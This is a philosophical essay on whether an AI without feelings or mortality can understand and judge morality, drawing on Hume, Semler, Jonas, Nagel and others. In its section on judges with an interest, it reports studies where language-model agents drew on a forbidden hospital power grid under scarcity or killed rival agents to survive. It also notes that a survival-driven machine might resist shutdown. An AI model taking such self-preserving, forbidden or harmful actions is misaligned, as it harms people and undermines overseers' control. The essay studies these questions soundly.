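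Hume begins his discussion of morals in Book 3 of the *Treatise* with a different argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume: Moral Philosophy* sets out in three steps. Morality influences what people feel and do; reason alone cannot do this; therefore morality does not come from reason alone. The first step is the weak one, because it must mean that moral judgements move people without help. A woman who judges that stealing is wrong may also want to do what is right, in which case her judgement could have come from reason and her motive from that desire. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) suggests that Hume gave his famous arguments a less prominent place in the *Enquiry* because he had come to think some of them defective, at least as the *Treatise* presents them. The five considerations in the *Enquiry*'s appendix do not include this argument in its original form.

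### The scratched finger

On Hume's theory, a preference can be monstrous without involving any mistake. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he remarks that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger does not offend against reason. He thinks a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads us to choose means that will not achieve our end.

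A machine might prefer to let a city burn rather than have one of its sensors scratched. If it believes the city is empty, it is mistaken about the facts. If the fire would melt the sensor too, it has chosen the wrong means. For Hume, once both errors are corrected, the machine's preference is not contrary to reason. He says the same of accepting one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, so he is not recommending selfishness. He would still condemn the machine, as he condemns Nero, but he would be expressing a human feeling about what it did, not identifying a flaw in its reasoning.

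This machine at least wants something, whereas a reasoner with no passions would have no preference between the sensor and the city. Hume writes in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* that without pleasure and pain we are largely incapable of passion, desire or action. If told about the fire, such a reasoner could list the consequences. It would make no logical error, but it would reach no moral verdict of its own. If it produced the sentence "this is wrong", it would be repeating what people say or predicting what they would feel. So Hume's theory does not support the claim that a machine without feelings would reach false moral conclusions.

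Machines do pursue goals, however, whether or not they feel anything, so it matters what counts as a passion. Hume thinks people often mistake "calm" passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, for reason because they disturb the mind so little. We know these passions more by their effects than by how they feel. In a machine, the goal of making people better off would have many of the effects of calm benevolence. Hume says that calm passions produce little emotion, which still implies some. But if the effects are what matter, a functional emotion might be enough, and a machine could make moral judgements in Hume's sense without being conscious.

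### When a feeling is fitting

In the *Treatise*, Hume says that when we call an action vicious, we mean only that, given our nature, we feel blame when we think about it. Taken literally, this makes moral claims reports about the speaker. Suppose one nurse says the transplant surgeon acted wrongly and another says he did not. If the first is reporting her anger and the second her lack of it, both are telling the truth and they do not disagree. A nurse too exhausted to feel anything could also truthfully say that the surgeon had done nothing wrong.

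Hume's fuller account avoids some of this. He observes that we may feel more warmly towards a diligent servant than towards Marcus Brutus as historians describe him, yet we do not call the servant the better man. We know that Brutus would move us more if we were as close to him. Similarly, a beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but we don't conclude that it has become less beautiful. People correct for distance and self-interest by taking "steady and general" points of view and considering how a person's character affects the people he deals with. When their feelings will not follow, they correct their language instead. Someone can therefore sincerely condemn an ancient crime as strongly as a recent one while feeling much less about it. Even on Hume's theory, then, a particular verdict does not require an equally strong feeling at the time, but it does require knowing what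 one would feel from closer up.

Neo-sentimentalists, such as Allan Gibbard, go further. On their view, to call an act wrong is to say that it would be fitting for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to feel angry. Fear, for example, is a fitting response to a dangerous dog but not to a harmless one. A woman whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful may feel guilty at a wedding, but she can decide that her guilt is not fitting and that she did nothing wrong. The exhausted nurse can likewise say that anger at the surgeon is fitting, though she is too tired to feel any. On this view the two nurses do disagree, because one thinks that anger at him is fitting and the other thinks it is not.

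A feeling can also be useful without being fitting. If a kidnapper will release his hostages only if you feel guilty for having had breakfast, you have an excellent reason to feel guilty, but eating breakfast was not wrong. Fittingness is harder to define. If "guilt is fitting" only means that the act was wrong, then defining a wrong act as one for which guilt is fitting is circular. Some neo-sentimentalists accept the circularity and say that we understand the two ideas together. Others say that calling a feeling fitting means endorsing a norm that permits or requires it.

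Either way, the theory makes wrongness a matter of feelings, but it does not immediately follow that whoever judges must have those feelings. A vet can know which foods make dogs sick without getting sick from them. To rule out a machine without emotions as a moral judge, a neo-sentimentalist must also argue that only someone who feels guilt and anger can tell when they are fitting.

### Learning "wrong" and learning "red"

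The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno offered such an argument in a 2016 chapter about robots, which Semler reports and criticises. Rodogno argues that we can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly only if we "master the normative attribution of certain emotions". He compares it with the concept "red", which he thinks consists partly of the experience of seeing red. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can sort ripe tomatoes from green ones and draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people can. But she cannot grasp the links between colours and states such as happiness, tiredness and calm, because those links depend on how the colours look. Similarly, he thinks a being without moral emotions would miss parts of morality that those emotions help us grasp. He applied this to the robots of the time and left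 open whether later ones might become full moral agents.

Hume had earlier made a similar comparison, likening vice and virtue to colours and sounds. He also wrote that if people had no natural sentiment of approval and blame, words such as "praiseworthy" and "odious" would be no more intelligible to them than an unknown language.

The first of Semler's three replies is that Rodogno sets the bar too high. She thinks the blind woman can fail to make some inferences without lacking the concept "red" altogether. People who discuss Jackson's Mary, for instance, generally assume that Mary has the concept before she leaves her black and white room. Semler is right about having a concept, but Rodogno could say that he is concerned with mastering it. The question is then whether the missing inferences affect moral verdicts. A missing inference need not affect what someone does, since a person who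 does not know why red seems a warm colour can still stop at a red light.

Her second reply is that the blind woman may be able to make the inferences after all. The blind woman can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and study the neural mechanisms behind the effect. She might also work out that red suggests anger, because it is the colour of fire and blood. A being without moral emotions could likewise learn how acts and emotions go together, and reason about morality without feeling those emotions. However, the inference about red works only because many people have already reported what they associate with the colour. It is less clear what the blind woman would say about a shade that nobody had yet seen.

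Semler's third reply is that we should not assume a being without moral emotions would misuse the word "wrong". Whether engineers can build one that uses it correctly may be an empirical question, and a philosophical zombie would use it exactly as humans do. But a zombie does so by definition, and it has functional emotions even though it feels nothing. If zombies are possible, correct use does not require felt emotions. A machine with neither felt nor functional emotions would be more like a Vulcan, and we cannot infer from the zombie example how well a Vulcan would use the word.

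Semler also answers Rodogno's related point that people need emotions during their moral development to acquire the concept. She agrees that emotions are important in how humans learn it, but thinks another kind of being might learn it from examples or explicit definitions.

The colour analogy may also fail because nobody has found a physical quantity that corresponds to wrongness. The blind woman's device works because physicists know which frequencies of light normally look red, and it can measure those frequencies without relying on anyone's reactions. The designers of a moral instrument would have to adjust it until its readings matched human reactions, so whether the analogy holds depends on how well a being could learn to predict those reactions.

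### The observer from outside

An anthropologist can learn a moral code she does not share. After a year in a village where people are furious with anyone who steps over a sleeping person, she can tell which acts will make the villagers angry, which excuses they will accept and which villagers are exaggerating. A superintelligence could study all of humanity in this way. If wrongness depends on human feelings, it seems that a good enough observer could know everything about right and wrong without having any of those feelings.

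Part of Hume's own account seems to invite this objection. Hume defines virtue as whatever gives a spectator the pleasing sentiment of approval. He says we then examine "a plain matter of fact", namely which actions have this effect, and look for what they have in common. That inquiry doesn't obviously require the investigator to feel approval. Judging a distant crime, as he describes it, is also close to making a prediction, since we say how strongly the crime would affect us if it were nearer.

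Hume would answer that the observer knows about disapproval but does not disapprove. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, he writes that we do not infer that a character is virtuous because it pleases us. In feeling that it pleases us in a particular way, we feel that it is virtuous. The anthropologist who says "that was wrong" in the village leaves "according to them" unsaid, so she can add without contradiction that she sees nothing wrong with it. Her answers can still be as accurate as those of someone who does disapprove. If a hospital needs to know whether people would condemn a new way of allocating beds, a machine that answers as she does may be what it needs.

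People's reactions are harder to predict in new kinds of cases. Suppose a new drug can end grief within an hour. In every case so far, someone has slipped it into a bereaved relative's drink, and people have been angry. Their anger might be about the secrecy or about cutting grief short, and both explanations fit these cases equally well. Now a widower openly takes the drug on the morning of his wife's funeral. If the anger was about secrecy, nobody should mind, but if it was about cutting grief short, people will be angry again.

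A person can imagine the widower cheerful at the graveside and notice her own reaction. The machine needs other evidence, such as how people respond to mourners who take sedatives or skip the funeral, and this will often be enough. It could also model how guilt and anger arise in the brain, as Semler's blind woman studies the effects of blue. If the model were right about every new case, some part of it would presumably have to respond to situations much as guilt and anger do in us. The machine would then contain something like a functional emotion, but would use it to forecast other people's behaviour rather than to guide its own.

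For a neo-sentimentalist, a machine that correctly predicts people's feelings may still make the wrong moral judgement, because those feelings may not be fitting. If a machine had judged a marriage between a black man and a white woman in 1900 by predicting the anger of white Americans, it would have called the marriage wrong, even though the anger was not fitting. To avoid this error, the machine would have to predict what people would feel after learning more and setting aside their own interests and prejudices. Hume's general point of view is one method for doing this. A machine could probably follow it better than most people, since Hume admits that our passions often don't change when we correct our judgements. But the machine would need a reason to choose that method over another, and it could not get one from a record of how people react.

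Suppose that after all these corrections, 55% of people think anger at the widower is fitting and 45% do not. The machine can report the split exactly. To conclude that he acted wrongly, it needs a further premise, such as "the majority's corrected feelings decide what is fitting", which the minority may reject. A human judge has no better evidence, because her own anger is only one more reaction, but she can take a side. If calling anger fitting means endorsing a norm for anger, then making a moral judgement means taking a side, and the machine has not done that by reporting the percentages.

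Perhaps a machine without feelings could endorse such a norm too. Someone who has never felt jealous can sincerely hold that it is not fitting to be jealous of a friend's success, though this person has other emotions and may be relying on them. If fittingness is a fact that does not depend on anyone's endorsement, a machine could try to discover it by reasoning, and it would be hard to explain why it had to feel anything first. The version of neo-sentimentalism that best excludes the machine is therefore the one on which a moral verdict expresses an attitude, and the machine lacks that attitude rather than a piece of information.

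### If other species feel differently

Hume says that the standard of reason rests on the nature of things and never changes, whereas the standard of taste, which includes moral taste, comes from "the internal frame and constitution of animals". In his *Letter to Francis Hutcheson, March 16, 1740*, he told his fellow sentimentalist that he wished he could avoid concluding that morality, because it rests on sentiment, concerns only human nature and human life. If morality came from reason, he wrote, it would be the same for all rational beings, but we could learn only from experience whether other beings have the same sentiments, and we have no experience of superior beings.

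Imagine an intelligent species whose members lay thousands of eggs and feel nothing when a hatchling starves, but feel horror when anyone breaks a promise. Unlike humans, they say it is not wrong to let a hatchling starve. A sentimentalist can interpret this disagreement in at least three ways.

1. "Wrong" means wrong by the speaker's own species' feelings. Both sides are then right, and they only seem to disagree. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that look plain yellow to us, and neither species is mistaken about the flowers.
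2. When humans say "wrong", the word always refers to what human feelings condemn, whoever does the act. The starvation is then wrong even though the parents do not care. But when they say "wrong", they mean something else, and they could say equally truly that our broken promises are monstrous in their sense.
3. Some feelings are fitting for every species. One side is then mistaken, but the standard that shows this cannot simply be what either species happens to feel. A sentimentalist who takes this option has moved a long way towards the view that reason finds moral truth.

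A superintelligence whose feelings differed from ours would be in the same position as the egg-layers. On the first two interpretations, humans could rightly condemn what it did, but they could not show it that it had erred by its own standard. This would be true however well it reasoned, and making it able to suffer would not change this unless it also came to care about what we care about.

On the first interpretation, a superintelligence with no feelings would have no moral standard of its own to rival human ones, so its moral statements could only be about the feelings of others. It could describe human standards more accurately than any human. But when a case affected several species, it would still have to choose which species' standards to apply, and on Hume's account it would have no preference among them.

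Feelings may also vary within a species. Hume thought that no nation or person had ever been entirely without moral sentiments, and that only disease or madness could destroy them. Studies of people with brain damage now test part of that claim. Even if he was right, people can all have moral sentiments and still direct them at different things. If two people's corrected feelings about the widower never converged, they would be in the same position on that question as humans and the egg-layers.

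## The view that only a being that can be hurt and can die has anything at stake

Hume thought that a reasoner without passions would not care whether a city burned. Some philosophers and engineers say this is because such a reasoner has nothing to lose. On this view, things matter to a living creature because it can be damaged and can die, so a machine that nothing can harm would have no stake in the questions it judges. Stewart writes that AI systems have "no skin in the game".

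In Greek myth, Prometheus can suffer but cannot die, like a mind with a thousand copies. An eagle eats his liver every day, and it grows back every night. A hospital's generator feels nothing but can break down permanently, so it would be mortal if breaking down counted as death.

### Life as something a creature has to do

The philosopher Hans Jonas held an account of life on which a machine that breaks down does not die. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he starts from metabolism. A stone goes on existing by staying as it is, but a living cell has to keep replacing the matter it consists of or it soon falls apart. An engine also takes in fuel, but the fuel doesn't become part of the engine, which can stand idle for a year and still be an engine. Because a cell has to act in order to exist, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, while nothing is good or bad for a stone.

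On this account, value and death came into existence together. In a creation myth reproduced in the online reader *Darwin's Jews*, Jonas calls mortality "the price which the new possibility of being had to pay for itself".

Jonas returned to the subject in a 1991 Amsterdam lecture, *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality*, later published in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (2009). He separates two senses of "mortal". The first is that a creature can die at any moment, which is the burden. This danger gives the creature needs and, if it is an animal, feeling. The second is that a creature must die eventually, which Jonas considers a blessing, because the old make way for newcomers who see the world afresh and because a limited life gives each of us a reason to make our days count.

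Only the first sense gives a creature a stake. Much of the benefit of the second goes to other people. A machine that ran a hospital for three hundred years might well become inflexible, but that would be a reason to retrain it whether or not it had anything to lose.

Jonas wanted this account of life to support ethics, which he believed rests on value in nature itself, as Henry (2022) explains in *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas*. Hume's point about "is" and "ought" is an obstacle, since the fact that sugar keeps a bacterium alive does not mean that anyone should feed it. But suppose Jonas is right. According to the publisher's summary of his *Mortality and Morality* (1996), his central idea is that our mortality is at the root of our responsibility to safeguard humanity's future. His best-known example of responsibility, from an earlier book, is a newborn baby, whose helplessness obliges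 whoever is there to look after it. The baby needs care because it can die, and it would need that care just as much if its nurse were immortal.

### What an endless life would lack

Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that people's lives would eventually stop mattering to them if they never died. Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, has taken an elixir that has kept her 42 for three hundred years. Everything now bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

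Williams thinks her boredom is no accident. We want some things only on the condition that we will be alive, such as a comfortable bed. Other desires, which he calls categorical, give us a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a novel or see a child grow up. Over an endless life, a person with a fixed character would eventually satisfy or tire of all her categorical desires. If her character kept changing instead, she would have new desires, but it is unclear why she should now look forward to a future that serves the aims of someone so different.

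John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams overlooks repeatable pleasures. Climbing a mountain to prove you can may be worth doing only once, but people return to music, food and sex throughout their lives without tiring of them, if they leave enough time in between. Fischer also thinks that an endless life could include stretches of boredom and still be worth living, as an ordinary life can. People already accept that their characters will change between 20 and 70, without concluding that they have no reason to want to reach 70.

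Even if Williams is right, little follows about a machine. A Vulcan cannot be bored, so it would not end up like Elina. A goal of curing malaria would give it a reason to keep running until it succeeded, and such a goal looks very much like a categorical desire. So a being might have a stake in the future, in roughly Williams's sense, without being mortal or feeling anything. Elina could also be too bored to care at all about the young man in the transplant case and still know that he wants to live.

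Martha Nussbaum made a different argument, about virtues, in *Mortal Immortals* (1989). Courage, as we know it, is a way of facing death and the risk of it, so the Greek gods could not have it. Their friendships would be shallower too, because no god could risk its life for another. Even justice would change, since much of it concerns sharing out food and other things people need to survive.

One could object that Prometheus was brave. He stole fire for humanity, and although he could not die for it, he could suffer. Courage requires some serious risk, and death is only one. A machine that risked nothing could not be brave, but it might still recognise bravery, as people who have never been in a burning building can tell a courageous firefighter from a reckless one. The firefighter might well resent an order to go in from a machine that could never burn. She would be objecting to the machine's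 standing to give the order, which could still be the right one.

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that valuing things depends on having to decide what is worth doing, which we must do because our time is so limited. If we could do everything eventually, we would have much less need to rank one thing above another. He adds that ideas such as health, safety and danger make sense to us only because we can come to harm.

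An undying machine would still have to rank things if it dealt with mortals. It could put off hearing a symphony indefinitely, but not seeing a friend who will die this evening. A hospital system with one free ambulance and two heart attack patients must choose between them immediately, however long the system itself will last, because the patients could die waiting.

Scheffler also asks us to imagine learning that an asteroid will kill everyone on Earth thirty days after our own peaceful death. He thinks many people would lose interest in projects such as cancer research, although the disaster would not shorten their own lives. If so, people have a large stake in what happens after they die, and having a stake involves more than protecting oneself.

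### Knowing what death takes away

None of these arguments shows that an immortal would be wrong about the badness of death. Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970) helps show what it would need to know. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead we do not exist. Nagel answered that death is bad for a person because it takes away the good things that more life would have contained, whether or not the person experiences the loss. For example, if a brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the condition of a contented infant, he has suffered a terrible misfortune, though he does not mind it.

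On this account, we judge how bad a death is by comparing the life the person had with the life they would otherwise have had. If the hospital kills the young man at 25 and he would otherwise have lived to 80, he loses 55 years and whatever good they would have held. A machine can make this comparison even if it cannot die. It may misjudge how good those years would have been, but a mortal doctor may also misjudge this.

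The argument that one must have felt pain to understand it is also hard to apply to death, because nobody who judges that killing is wrong has experienced death in the way that people who condemn torture have experienced pain. Mortals do know what it is like to expect to die, which an immortal would not. On Nagel's account, however, the dread of death is a separate harm from death itself. Someone who dies in her sleep at 25 without ever having thought about death loses as many years of life as she would have if she had dreaded it.

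Mortality may explain why we value things, but it does not follow that only mortals can know what is valuable. Perhaps people would never have invented medicine if they had not feared death, but a chemist without that fear can still discover that a drug works. The conclusion needs a further premise, such as that knowing something is valuable requires valuing it, and that only mortals can value anything. The first half of that premise is close to sentimentalism. The second half is doubtful, because an immortal parent could presumably love a mortal child.

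A weaker and more plausible claim is that an immortal would make certain mistakes unless it took care. Suppose the hospital system puts two men on a two-year waiting list for hip operations. If one has forty years to live and the other has four, the second will spend half of his remaining life in pain. A being with unlimited time might treat the two delays as equal. But this is a mistake about the patients, and the system can correct it by looking up how long people live.

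### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers have concluded that if machines lack a stake, engineers should give them one. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, and propose that it should have the goal of preserving itself. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as temperature and blood chemistry within the range that life requires. Man and Damasio think an organism can tell from its feelings how well this is going.

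Most robots don't need information about their own condition, because people keep them charged and repaired. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, in Science News, describes a proposed robot with a soft body full of sensors. The robot could detect a cut in its "skin" and repair it. Man and Damasio suggest two rules for it: feel good and feel empathy. They think the second rule would keep a robot that wants to survive from becoming dangerous to people.

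Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes both of them, went further and called vulnerable, fully empathic AI necessary to prevent "sociopathic robots". In their view, working on cognitive empathy alone produces machines that can read people's feelings but have no reason to respect them. Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that Damasio has since received a US patent for his idea, and adds that such machines may be some way off. In the version Crable describes, a machine tries to keep variables representing its "health" in balance, and undesired actions upset the balance. But somebody has to decide which actions are undesired, and if the designers decide that stealing organs improves the machine's health, the machine will have a stake in stealing them.

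Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive care for others from vulnerability. They define a terminal state as one from which an agent can reach no other state. A video game character that dies is not mortal in this sense, because the game restarts. A mortal agent has to avoid terminal states, and they argue that the best way to do so over a long period is to keep as many options open as possible. They measure this with empowerment, which, in the simplest case, where each action has only one possible outcome, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach four situations has an empowerment of 2 bits. If an injury leaves it only two, it has 1 bit. In a terminal state, every action leads to the same situation, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub>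 1 = 0.

Other agents can add to these options or reduce them. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that cooperation usually creates more options in the long run than conflict does, so a mortal agent has a reason to keep others healthy and capable. It may eventually treat reliable partners as part of itself.

This gives the agent a reason to help those who are useful to it. A dying patient who will never return the favour offers the hospital system no extra options, and someone else could use his bed. A superintelligence might find very few people useful. Christov-Moore and colleagues also admit that a machine that wants to survive might resist being shut down. They answer that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous still, but give no evidence for this.

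### What the simulations found

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether vulnerable agents help each other. Their simplest simulation imitates an experiment in which one monkey has food and another, behind a mesh, has none. Each of two agents has either high or low energy. At each step, an agent with high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. Only one agent, the Possessor, can act. It can either eat or pass food to the other agent, the Partner.

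The Possessor learns to reduce a number called its drive, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. In one condition, it had no information about the Partner's energy. In a second, it could observe that energy, which corresponds to cognitive empathy. In a third, corresponding to affective empathy, Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own, so the Partner's low energy raised the Possessor's drive by about 1.5. A fourth condition combined the second and third.

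The Possessor learned to feed its Partner only when their drives were coupled. Seeing that the Partner was starving made no difference on its own. In a later version, the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor and infer the Partner's state from its expressions. Pairs survived for about 350 steps with cognitive empathy alone and for more than 2,000 with coupling. Combining the two worked best, because the Possessor could then bring food when the Partner needed it.

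The Possessor was vulnerable in every condition, so vulnerability alone was not enough to make it help. It helped when the researchers included the Partner's welfare in its goal. They did not test a Possessor whose only goal was the Partner's welfare and which had no energy of its own to lose, but such an agent would have had even more reason to pass the food.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, looked more directly at what death adds. Their simulated agent starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall, and it dies at zero. Partners ask it questions, politely or in a businesslike way. It can answer or refuse, and it can appeal for protection or offer an exchange. A partner who responds well shields it from most of the damage in that round. After sixty rounds, Chen and Chen copied each agent and continued its life under each of three sets of rules. Under the first,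 damage was permanent. Under the second, the agent's health returned to its earlier level after every round. Under the third, it took no damage and collected points instead.

All three kinds of agent kept what they had learned about which appeal worked with which kind of request. Choosing the right appeal raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points under every set of rules. The mortal agents' choices depended slightly more on their health, by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (completely different behaviour). They were also the only agents that lived longer when they chose well, by about one round out of forty. Mortality therefore gave these agents' appeals lasting consequences for the agents themselves, but they still chose whichever appeal would get them protected, and nothing in the experiment made them care about their partners.

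### When the judge has an interest

Courts do not let a judge hear a case about a company in which she owns shares, because she has a stake in the outcome. Hume's general point of view also requires us to set our own interests aside. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger suspects that our will to live biases what we think about existence.

Researchers have seen something similar in language models that play characters who can die. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a simulation in which four copies of a model each used one unit of power per turn and had to last thirteen turns. The copies could draw on a shared battery or take ten units at a time from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The instructions forbade using the grid and said that doing so directly harmed humans. In nearly half of the eleven models tested, scarcity substantially increased unethical behaviour,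 although all four copies could have survived by sharing the battery fairly. Some models also took power from the grid when they had plenty, so the threat of death cannot explain everything they did.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which two agents had little energy and no way to find more. Each could share its energy or kill the other and take its remaining energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The two Claude models never attacked, and one of them shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%.

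These were 2024 and 2025 models, with only about six trials each, judging by the percentages. A model loses nothing when its character dies, so it may just have been continuing a survival story the way such stories often go. The results are weak evidence about machines with a real stake, but they do show that agents under the same threat can kill or share, depending on what else they have learned. Mohammadi and Yavari reduced use of the grid by up to 54% by adding a variable that worked like guilt, without changing what the agents stood to lose.

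Having something at stake can still improve a judgement by making the judge more careful. An engineer who has to live under the bridge she designs will probably check her calculations. But the improvement comes from the extra effort, and a machine can check its calculations a thousand times without having anything at stake.

### Copies, resets and backups

In *AIs are not people* (2026), Taylor Belrose, a former researcher on the inner workings of AI systems, argues that no AI could have anything at stake in the way that living things do. Belrose starts from the fact that people can copy, reset and rerun an AI. An organism lives through each moment once, keeps gaining and losing memories, and can't be restored from a backup. Belrose concludes that AIs can never be conscious or have moral status, however intelligent they become.

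This rules out the engineers' solution as well. Belrose thinks that AIs might survive for billions of years and even rewrite their own programs, but would still lack moral value because a program controls them. The essay points out that rocks are better at surviving than animals. Chen and Chen's experiment illustrates the worry. They called death in their simulation irreversible, but they had saved a copy of every agent beforehand and could have restarted any that died.

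It is less clear why being copyable should prevent a being from feeling anything. If a machine duplicated a woman with a headache, her head would presumably still hurt. Belrose could reply that bodies are too fluid and intricate to copy exactly. Even if that is true, it only shows that people and computers differ, and we would still need a reason to think this difference matters for consciousness. Some living things can also be paused. Human embryos that were frozen for years have grown into children who are as conscious as anyone else.

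Belrose also argues that the view that machines can feel has an unacceptable consequence. Digital minds would be cheap to make and run, so if they could be happy, there would be a case for replacing humanity with them. Many people will find that conclusion repugnant, but it depends on further moral premises, such as that a new happy life can make up for the loss of an existing one. Someone could reject those premises and still accept that machines can feel.

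A machine that can be copied can still lose something. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI who has an expensive backup made once a year. If an accident destroyed her eleven months after her last backup, the restored Shriya would remember nothing of those months, including any friends she had made. Schwitzgebel concludes that death would be a matter of degree for such beings. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) make a similar legal distinction between permanently deleting a system and suspending it while preserving its current state and its weights, the numbers set by training. They argue that even if some future AIs had a right to go on existing, the law could allow a dangerous one to be suspended.

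Someone could also change a machine's goals while leaving it running. If engineers changed the malaria system's goal from curing the disease to selling advertising, the system would survive but stop working on a cure. By its original standards, that would be worse than being deleted while a faithful copy continued the work. Such a system would have a large stake in whether people get malaria but little stake in its own survival.

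## The view that a being without feelings can understand morality

Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz helped to supervise, has written the most detailed reply to her. Semler agrees that a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, but denies that it has to feel anything. She imagines computer scientists asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give the robot any ability except consciousness. She argues that a moral agent needs to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and that the robot could do all of this.

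The robot would still need what philosophers call access consciousness. A philosophical zombie has this too, because it only means that a being's memory and reasoning can use the information it holds.

### Acting without feeling anything

On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but the belief has no particular feel. A teacher may want a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, without feeling any longing for it.

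Some theories tie desire to pleasure. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire. This doesn't refute those theories, because a desire might still be a tendency to feel pleased when something happens, just as fragility is a tendency to break when dropped, even though breaking is separate from fragility. The robot could then have no desires. Her better point is that the pleasure view is only one theory among several, and that on the most popular one a desire is whatever works together with beliefs to produce action.

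Semler's examples also don't by themselves establish her conclusion. A conscious person may have many beliefs and desires that she does not feel, but it doesn't follow that a being could have beliefs and desires while feeling nothing at all. To support that further claim, Semler relies on the leading theories of belief, which define a belief by what it represents, how it makes sense of behaviour or what it causes, without reference to feeling.

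### The third-person concept of pain

Toddlers act intentionally, but they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Having moral concepts probably also involves telling moral rules from conventions. A child who can do this sees that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

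Many concepts are connected with experience but do not depend on it. A person can know what sandpaper is without ever having touched any. Pain is the hardest case for Semler, who distinguishes two concepts of it. We use a first-person concept when we think about our own pain from the inside, and a third-person concept when we think about someone else's. If a neighbour has toothache, we think of it as something that makes him hold his jaw and that he badly wants to end.

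The robot would have only the third-person concept of pain. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain affects how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler says this is enough for it to know its obligations and how to fulfil them. A robot dentist with this knowledge could work out that it ought to use an anaesthetic before drilling, and how much to use.

But the third item on her list is a moral claim, which the robot cannot deduce from the other two. Semler could fairly answer that humans need the same premise. However, the robot would presumably learn it from people, whereas someone who has had a toothache may think she found it out for herself.

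### Responding to reasons

Semler uses an example to divide responsiveness to reasons into parts. Aleks can walk home by a short route, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one on which nobody gets hurt. To respond to reasons, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his decision, so that he would choose differently if the bystander moved away.

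Someone may firmly believe that he should not cause pain but often fail to notice it because he cannot read faces. If a friend tells him that he is hurting someone, he has the information he lacked, and Semler thinks it does not matter how he got it. She concedes that a robot without feelings might have to be better than people at using such other sources of information.

Véliz objects that a moral agent must feel the pull of its reasons. Semler points out that people often follow a reason when they feel no pull, or when they feel equally strong pulls in opposite directions. If we discovered that a woman had made sensible and flexible moral decisions for years without feeling anything, we would not conclude that she had been ignoring the reasons. This seems right, and it means the robot would differ from the for-profit college's algorithm, which could not question its task. It also supports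 Semler's claim that the robot could be responsible for what it does. The robot might deserve praise, even though praising it to make it happy would be pointless.

### Six abilities and a promise

A robot could respond to moral reasons by looking them up in a rulebook, without knowing why the rules are right. Semler uses an account by the philosopher Alison Hills to explain what more it would need. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses why it seems odd to settle a moral question by taking someone's word for it. If a friend tells you that eating meat is wrong, you may know that it is wrong without understanding why. Hills thinks moral understanding is more like being able to swim, which people learn by practising, and she breaks it down into six abilities.

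Suppose a dying man asks his friend Ruth to give his daughter a box of letters, and Ruth promises to do it. After the funeral she is tempted to throw the box away, since he will never know. That would be wrong, because she gave her word and he relied on it for something he could no longer do himself. To understand why, on Hills's account, an agent must be able to:

1. Follow someone else's explanation. If the man's sister explains why Ruth must deliver the box, the agent can see that her reason is the promise and not the value of the letters.
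2. Explain it in its own words. The agent might say that his death took away his chance to make other arrangements, and did not release Ruth.
3. Get from the reason to the conclusion. Told only what Ruth promised and that he relied on her, the agent concludes that she should not throw the box away.
4. Do the same in a similar case. Told that a carpenter left his tools with a neighbour who promised to pass them on to his apprentice, and then emigrated, the agent concludes that the neighbour should not sell them.
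5. Get from the conclusion to the reason. Told only that it would be wrong for Ruth to throw the box away, the agent picks out the promise, and not the risk that someone will find out.
6. Do the same in a similar case. Told that it would be fine for Ruth to keep the box if the man had changed his mind before he died, the agent explains that he would have released her from the promise.

Semler says that none of these abilities requires consciousness, because they are all abilities to reason and apply concepts. This is very plausible for Ruth's promise, because the man is dead and the agent has no suffering of his to imagine. A current language model can exercise all six abilities in this example. But the fourth and sixth abilities cover any number of similar cases, and the agent has to tell which differences between them matter. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025),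 Semler argued that the AI systems of the time had only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires.

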